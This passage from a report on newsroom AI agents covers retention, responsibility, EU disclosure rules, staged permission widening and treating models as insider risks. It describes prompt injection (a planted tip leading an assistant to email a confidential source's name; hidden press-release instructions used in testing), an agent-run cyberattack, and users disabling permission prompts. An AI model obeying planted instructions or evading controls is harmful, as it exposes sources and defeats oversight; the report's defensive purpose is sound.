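Different records need different retention periods. Complaints about published stories can arrive years later, so the record of who changed a story should last at least that long. The text of searches through source material might be kept for only a few weeks. Long-term memory makes such short retention harder, since Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the records behind a stored note for as long as the note exists. It is therefore better to give an agent that works with confidential sources no long-term memory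 and, for most tasks, better still to give it no access to source material.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the tips assistant has leaked the nurse's name and the newspaper has a perfect log. Its staff can use the log to trace the email to the search, and the search to a line planted in a tip about a planning dispute. That identifies the technical fault, which the developers or the supplier then have to fix.

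A manager who allows one assistant to read tips, search the shared drive and send email is responsible for the combination. If three people each approved one of those permissions, the newspaper has to decide whose job it was to consider them together.

The editor has to decide what the newspaper owes the nurse: how to warn her, whether to hold the story, and what to tell readers. The software supplier can't make these editorial decisions. The nurse would probably bring any legal claim against the newspaper, which might then try to recover the cost from a supplier under its contract.

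Shah and Kathrotia similarly distinguish tracing a technical failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility. They also cite a theoretical analysis of teams of people and agents. Once a team's combined autonomy passes a certain threshold and its members' actions feed back into one another, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once. According to the analysis, only restricting autonomy solves this problem; audits don't. The result holds within a mathematical model, so it doesn't establish that any newsroom has reached the threshold. But it suggests assigning responsibility before agents start to direct one another, because a better log may not settle who is responsible afterwards.

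Marc Maleh, chief technology officer at the agency Huge, told Digiday that clients wanted to know whether the agency, the supplier, the brand or the agent's user would be liable if an agent produced a harmful result. Guda and colleagues report that the US financial regulator FINRA holds that the firms it oversees "remain responsible" for decisions that generative AI influences, however autonomous the system. A publisher would be wise to assume that it is responsible for its agents too, since a person whom a story libels is likely to pursue the outlet that published it.

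### Appointing an official, or taking the blame personally

Some large broadcasters have created posts for responsible AI. According to the Reuters Institute, James Fletcher's team at the BBC covers the whole corporation and works in three areas: governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation and data science. A separate Editorial Policy unit owns the editorial principles, and Fletcher's team makes sure that AI doesn't undermine them. Fletcher wants AI governance to resemble the BBC's editorial culture, in which thousands of people make decisions about fairly significant risks every day and consult a central team when they need help.

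Veronika Macurova Krizova, an intellectual property lawyer, has held a new post at Czech Television since January 2026, covering AI governance, staff knowledge of AI and the ethical adoption of AI. She also wants to find practical ways for journalists to protect themselves against manipulation, which would include hostile material that an agent reads. The Finnish broadcaster Yle has a dedicated responsible AI team.

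These posts put someone in charge of the rules but don't automatically make anyone answerable for a particular agent. It is unclear from the Reuters Institute's account whether Fletcher, Krizova or their counterpart at Yle can revoke an agent's credential or stop it in the middle of a task. Without that power, an official who learns of a leak has to find someone who has it. Many newsrooms have no such official. In a study of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, 57% reported no AI representation in their organisations.

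At the small outlets that let agents publish, it is easier to tell who is responsible. Ryan Merket of RuntimeWire told Kahn that his editorial responsibility begins before an article exists, when he builds the system, sets its standards and decides what it can publish automatically. If a story is wrong or unfair, he said, "it is my problem to fix". Emilio Salmeri of Redazione Zero said, "The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me." He said his charter's strictest rules apply where his own responsibility is greatest.

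Both statements usefully give readers and lawyers a person to hold responsible. Tameez (2026), in *Who answers for an AI journalist?*, quotes a contrasting case from Alberto Puliafito's article for the trade site The Fix. Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter previously presented as "Dr.", is now labelled an "AI Research Agent", but the work still has no named person behind it.

Accepting the blame doesn't make a mistake less likely, though. Salmeri doesn't read stories before publication, so he may learn of an error only when a reader complains, and he will need good records to find its cause. A founder's promise to take responsibility helps only as far as the founder can repair the damage. A broadcaster has more money and specialists, but its staff can pass a problem from one department to another.

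A larger newsroom can make responsibility as clear as it is for the founders by naming one owner for every agent. The owner would review the agent's log, know what it can access and be able to switch it off without asking permission. A named editor would separately answer for anything published with the agent's help. If an agent has no owner, the newsroom should withdraw its credentials until someone takes on the role.

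### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or edit text, and publishes it to inform people about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or altered it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a separate law postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but didn't postpone this rule.

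The exception matters most to news organisations, because a newspaper doesn't have to label the text if it meets two conditions. According to the Act's wording, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the text must have gone through "a process of human review or editorial control", and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on 20 July that cover the exception. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, reports that they require substantive human review, not just a cursory check. The guidelines describe public interest broadly, from politics, justice and health to cultural and scientific developments open to public debate, so most news would probably count. Greenberg Traurig had found the same broad rule and narrow exception in the earlier draft.

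Salmeri accepts responsibility for what Redazione Zero publishes, which appears to meet the second condition. But the exception requires both conditions, and no person reviews the articles before publication, so it probably doesn't cover them. The site would then have to tell readers clearly that AI produced the text, no later than when they first see it. An Italian newspaper whose editor reads and corrects every AI draft could publish without that notice.

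Krizova, who took part in the working groups that helped develop the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, doubts that the exceptions will work well in practice and questions what counts as meaningful oversight. If an editor approves forty drafts in an hour, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the review was substantive.

An agent's permissions can also affect whether the exception applies. According to Stephenson Harwood, the exception is lost if AI materially changes the text after the editor approves it. Suppose an editor approves a story at 5 p.m., and at 5.20 an agent rewrites the opening for phone readers. The publisher then has to get the new version reviewed or disclose the use of AI. If the CMS locks approved stories, or the agent's credential covers only drafts, the agent can't make such a change by accident. The audit trail can provide evidence of whether the exception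 still applies, because it records who reviewed which version and whether an agent changed the text afterwards.

Suppliers of generative AI have a separate duty to add marks that software can detect. Reed Smith notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such a mark may help show that a model produced some text, but not who requested or approved it.

The rule on text also applies only to what an organisation publishes. It doesn't require a newspaper to tell anyone that an agent has searched its subscriber database or opened a reporter's notes. A publisher can label every article correctly and still not know which member of staff asked for the search.

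## When should an agent's permissions be widened?

Once an agent has worked for a few months without obvious trouble, somebody will probably suggest letting it do more. The agent is expected to move from reading to drafting, then to making changes that a person approves, and finally to making small changes that nobody checks in advance.

Suppose the invented newspaper has an agent that helps to tag old stories by topic, so that readers can find everything about school closures on one page. Its access might grow like this:

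1. **Reading.** The agent searches published stories and reports which ones lack tags.
2. **Drafting.** It writes suggested tags in a separate list, which has no effect on the website.
3. **Changing with approval.** It adds tags to a story after the newspaper's librarian approves them.
4. **Changing alone, within limits.** It adds tags from an agreed list to no more than 50 stories a day. The CMS keeps the old tags so that staff can restore them.

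The move from the third stage to the fourth removes only the approval gate. The agent may keep the same credential, because it can already write to the CMS.

Even a tag can hurt somebody. If the agent files a story about a burglary victim under "convicted burglars", her name appears on a page beside offenders' names. The newspaper could leave tags about crime and health off the agreed list and have the CMS reject them.

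### Forecasts and observed changes

In *The agentic shift*, Peter Barr-Watson, chief technology officer of the British news publisher the Independent, describes AI as a chatbot in 2024, a copilot in 2025 and a colleague in 2026. He wants editors to manage agents as well as they manage freelancers. His example is an internal revenue report produced by four agents. The first fetches figures from the finance systems, the second writes and runs code to calculate the changes, the third compares the results with past figures, and the fourth drafts a summary. If the third agent finds an anomaly, the process stops, and the software either restarts the earlier steps or alerts a person.

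These agents take many steps without supervision, but they only read, calculate and draft, so none of them needs permission to alter the finance records. The Independent requires staff to edit and rewrite all AI-generated content before publication. Barr-Watson's "colleague" therefore has more freedom than a chatbot to organise its work, but not necessarily more power over the newspaper's systems.

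Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* forecast that newsrooms would start to make full use of agents' capabilities during the year. It drew on a November and December 2025 survey of 280 senior people at publishers in 51 countries and territories. Among respondents, 44% rated AI as very important for coding and product development, up 16 percentage points in a year, and 29% said the same of newsgathering. Only 13% called the effect of their current AI projects transformational, while 42% called it limited.

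These answers measure interest in AI, not how much access publishers plan to give agents. The respondents were invited industry leaders, not a representative sample. Some of the forecast's main examples, such as simulated focus groups that editors can consult about headlines, also require little access to newsroom systems.

Nieman Lab, which covers the future of journalism, published several forecasts for 2027 that don't follow the four stages. In *The year AI upends the natural order*, Gina Chua (2026) expects new kinds of work to appear and doubts that progress will be linear. Chua compares agents to electric power. Factories first used electricity to replace steam and kept their old layout for decades before realising that each machine could have its own power. If agents develop in the same way, a newsroom may have to set permissions for a job that no employee has ever done.

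Robin Kwong (2026), in *Newsroom AI agents should help people talk about the news*, predicts that newsrooms will put agents into their community channels and discussion forums. These agents would join in without waiting for a question, help moderate, recall earlier conversations and pass story ideas to journalists. Kwong wants newsrooms to write standards for how such agents act as well as what they say. Such an agent would start with permissions that agents would normally be expected to receive late, because it would read messages from strangers and post to the public from its first day. A cautious newsroom could first have it draft replies for a moderator.

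Publishers may move in different directions. Benjamin Toff (2026), in *Artisanal, organic, all-natural news*, expects some to replace whole newsrooms with people who operate AI and others to emphasise original reporting by humans.

The changes publishers have already made are more modest than most of these forecasts. At Semafor, bots read the news budget (the internal list of planned stories) and alert the relevant editor or reporter. Chua, an executive editor at large there, points out that nobody had this job before. Bots at the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat watch public Telegram channels and alert journalists to developing news. According to the Reuters Institute, 150 Reuters journalists use a tool that extracts key facts from press releases for them to verify, and the tool has halved the average time to send one type of alert.

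In all three cases, software reads material and reports what it finds to a journalist. The New York Times has likewise extended its agents to more users and subjects, but has not publicly described giving them any power to change stories. The outlets whose agents publish automatically have built their work around AI from the start, as Kahn explains, so they are not examples of an agent gaining that power in stages.

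### How programmers' habits changed

The best measurements of growing trust come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

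In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So an interruption is weak evidence that somebody was watching for dangerous actions.

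The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals changed. It covered people who had joined within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or had a serious accident with it, were less likely to reach that number. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

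Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that greater autonomy can work well. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A model classified which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

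That conclusion is about ability, and none of these measurements includes harmful actions that went unnoticed. A user who has noticed no harm so far may have a safe agent or may have been lucky, and either way may decide to stop requiring approval for the agent's actions.

People may also trust agents largely because they can reverse most of what agents do. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A programmer can test a code change and restore the old version if it fails, but a journalist may need several phone calls to check one sentence and can't retrieve a sent email. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may grow more slowly in fields where work is hard to check, such as law, medicine and finance. Journalism is probably another such field.

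### How much a clean record proves

A newsroom can calculate what a run of successes rules out. Let *p* be the chance that an agent fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

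*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. At 50 runs a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean one failure every two days on average.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at 50 runs a day | Failures the bound still allows at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
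| 30 | about 10% | Less than a day | 5 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days | 1 every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 days | 1 every 20 days |
| 54,750 | about 0.005% | 3 years | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a newspaper that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one a year needs three years without a failure. It needs three years however often the agent runs, because a busier agent produces evidence faster but also has more chances to fail.

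One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of about 2%.

At the third stage, the newspaper has to judge the agent by the tags it suggested, not the tags the librarian approved. Otherwise her corrections would hide the agent's errors, and the newspaper might stop requiring her approval even though she had been catching those errors.

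The runs must also be independent and varied. If 280 of the 300 stories were football reports, the newspaper has learned little about how the agent tags anything else.

### When the record stops counting

The bound applies only while the conditions stay the same. When a supplier replaces the model, the count restarts at zero, even if the new model is better on average, because it may fail on stories the old one handled correctly. Staff can use the model version in the log to tell which runs still count.

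An agent's record with its existing tools may not be a reliable guide to how it would use a new one. If an agent has summarised 3,000 tips without leaking anything but had no way to send information out, its record provides no evidence about what it would do with an email account. A good record on council stories also does not carry over to court reports, where a small mistake about a defendant could be libellous.

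Attackers can make an agent's record out of date even if the newsroom changes nothing. If none of the 300 tips contained a planted instruction, the newspaper hasn't tested its agent against prompt injection. Attackers also look for messages an agent handles badly, so a low failure rate on ordinary tips is weak evidence that the agent can withstand an attack.

Attackers can also change their targets. Skilled hackers used to be rare, Chua writes, so their employers saved them for valuable targets, but hacking is now cheap. Chua cites attempts to raise the temperature of refrigerators in French grocery stores and a similar attack on France's blood supply. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) cites a November account by Google's threat researchers of the first known cyberattack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. A local newspaper shouldn't assume it is safe because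 nobody attacked it last year.

### Treating a model as a possible insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that no model should have authority just because it is capable. He writes that engineers can trace what ordinary software does to particular code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal settings. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. An assurance from the model's supplier doesn't relieve a company of responsibility for those actions.

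Nadella wants companies to treat the most advanced models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He doesn't assume that the models are malicious. Companies already manage this risk among employees by identifying them, limiting their privileges and logging their activity. For AI, he wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", with controls outside the model. Models can test one another, but a model that monitors another may be just as hard to understand as the one it monitors.

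*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven principles in Nadella's proposal. They include keeping evidence of every meaningful action and using audits that don't depend on the model under review. Nadella also wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task.

Neely, who advises companies and boards, compares this with a bank. An analyst doesn't get the right to sign for the bank's treasury account just by being brilliant. Different people judge ability and grant authority, and the bank records who holds authority in an audited register. In a newsroom, the tagging agent's record helps to show its ability, but whether it should work alone also depends on what one wrong tag could do.

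The comparison with employees has limits, and most of them are reasons for more caution. A librarian trusted after ten years' service is still the same person, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight under the same product name. An agent can also repeat one error across thousands of stories within hours, and it doesn't fear losing its job. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it benefits if companies follow Nadella's advice, but that advice closely resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for ordinary programs in 1975.

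### How to widen one permission

The newspaper should add one permission at a time. If the tagging agent gains the right to add tags, edit headlines and post in the staff chat in the same week, it will be harder to find the cause of a problem. The newspaper should also check each new permission against those the agent already has.

The next step is a trial without live effects. For a month, the agent suggests tags for real stories while the librarian tags the same stories without seeing its suggestions. If she saw them first, she might accept wrong tags that she would not have chosen herself. Staff then compare the two lists and examine every difference, since some of the errors will be hers.

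The trial should also include hostile material, scored separately from the ordinary stories. A tester might hide a line in a press release telling the agent to tag a company under "best employers", or to remove the tags from a story about its safety record. After each failed attempt, the tester should try again with different wording, as a real attacker would. If the agent follows a hidden instruction, that is a good reason not to widen its permissions. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the agent is secure, because a later attacker may find something the tester missed.

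The newspaper has to decide what counts as a pass before it sees the test results, and give somebody the power to refuse, because a test is of little use if the launch will go ahead whatever the result. The Reuters Institute describes how the Washington Post launched an AI-generated podcast service even though internal tests had found misattributed quotes and misinterpreted facts.

If the agent passes, the newspaper can record the new permission in a register like the one Neely describes.

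| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | Add tags from the agreed list to published stories, at most 50 a day |
| Not included | Crime and health tags; headlines, text and pictures |
| Evidence | 3,000 trial suggestions with no serious error; 200 hostile tests |
| Conditions | Current model, tools and instructions |
| Owner | Head of the archive |
| Approved by | Managing editor, after a check by the security team |
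| Expires | 9 March 2027, a Tuesday |
| Withdrawal | Any change outside the limits, any missing log entry, or a new model version |

The owner and the approver are different people because the head of the archive gains most from faster tagging. The owner checks a sample of the agent's work every week, including stories where nothing seems wrong.

The permission ends on its expiry date unless the managing editor renews it. If everyone forgets, the agent loses access, and somebody will notice that the tagging has stopped. Without an expiry date, a forgotten permission would stay in place indefinitely. It is better to set the expiry date for a quiet day than for election night, when an editor might renew anything to keep the work moving. This standing permission is separate from the extra access an agent may borrow for part of a single task.

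Teams need to set the rules for withdrawing permissions before anything goes wrong, because people who depend on an agent will find reasons to keep it running. When the tagging agent gets a new model version, the team could return it to the third stage until it passes the tests again. If the agent makes a change outside its limits, it should lose write access that day, because the CMS was supposed to prevent such changes. Stopping an agent mid-task can leave work half done, so its owner also needs a list of what it had already changed.

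Withdrawing a permission is practical only if the newspaper can still do the work another way. If it reassigns the librarian as soon as the agent begins working alone, it will have nobody to approve tags when the agent has to return to the third stage. The owner may then feel they have to leave a faulty agent running.

### The cost of keeping limits tight

A newsroom that widens permissions slowly may miss out on a lot of useful work its agents could do. Barr-Watson argues that companies stall when they only give everyone a general licensed assistant. In his view, staff write emails slightly faster, but the economics of the newsroom don't change. He expects larger gains where technical and editorial staff build agents together for particular jobs.

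Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when people use them more freely, but the evidence that people approve routine prompts almost automatically supports this part of its argument.

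Tight limits can also push staff towards something less safe. Anthropic explains that Claude Code users who grew tired of approving actions could either set up a sandbox, which needed configuring for each new capability, or turn off all permission prompts with one setting. The second option was much easier, but Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations. Similarly, a reporter whose approved agent can't open a long court judgment might paste it into a personal chatbot account. The newsroom would then have no log, no contract with the supplier and no way to withdraw access.

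Newsrooms have good reason to decide quickly about low-risk permissions. An agent that can only search published stories doesn't need a three-month trial, and approving such requests within a day gives staff less reason to use unapproved tools. Permissions that could do more damage can have a longer trial and expire sooner.

The case for widening permissions quickly is much weaker for publishing and for opening files on confidential sources. Suppose a newspaper would tolerate no more than one exposed source in ten years. By the 3/*n* calculation, it would need thirty years without an exposure to be 95% confident that its agent met that standard. The model, tools, task and attackers would also have to stay the same throughout, so no agent will ever have such a record.

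Permission for these actions therefore has to depend on something other than past performance, such as a limit on the damage a failure could do. A newspaper might automatically publish football scores if ordinary software copies them from an official feed and the agent can't add any text, so that a libellous sentence can't reach the website whatever the model generates.

A newspaper could run a model on a computer with no outside connection, load the source files for one investigation, and let only that investigation's reporters see the answers. The agent could still misread a document, and a reporter could copy a name into the wrong message. If a source agreed to speak on the understanding that only one reporter would read the notes, the newspaper should ask her before giving an agent access.
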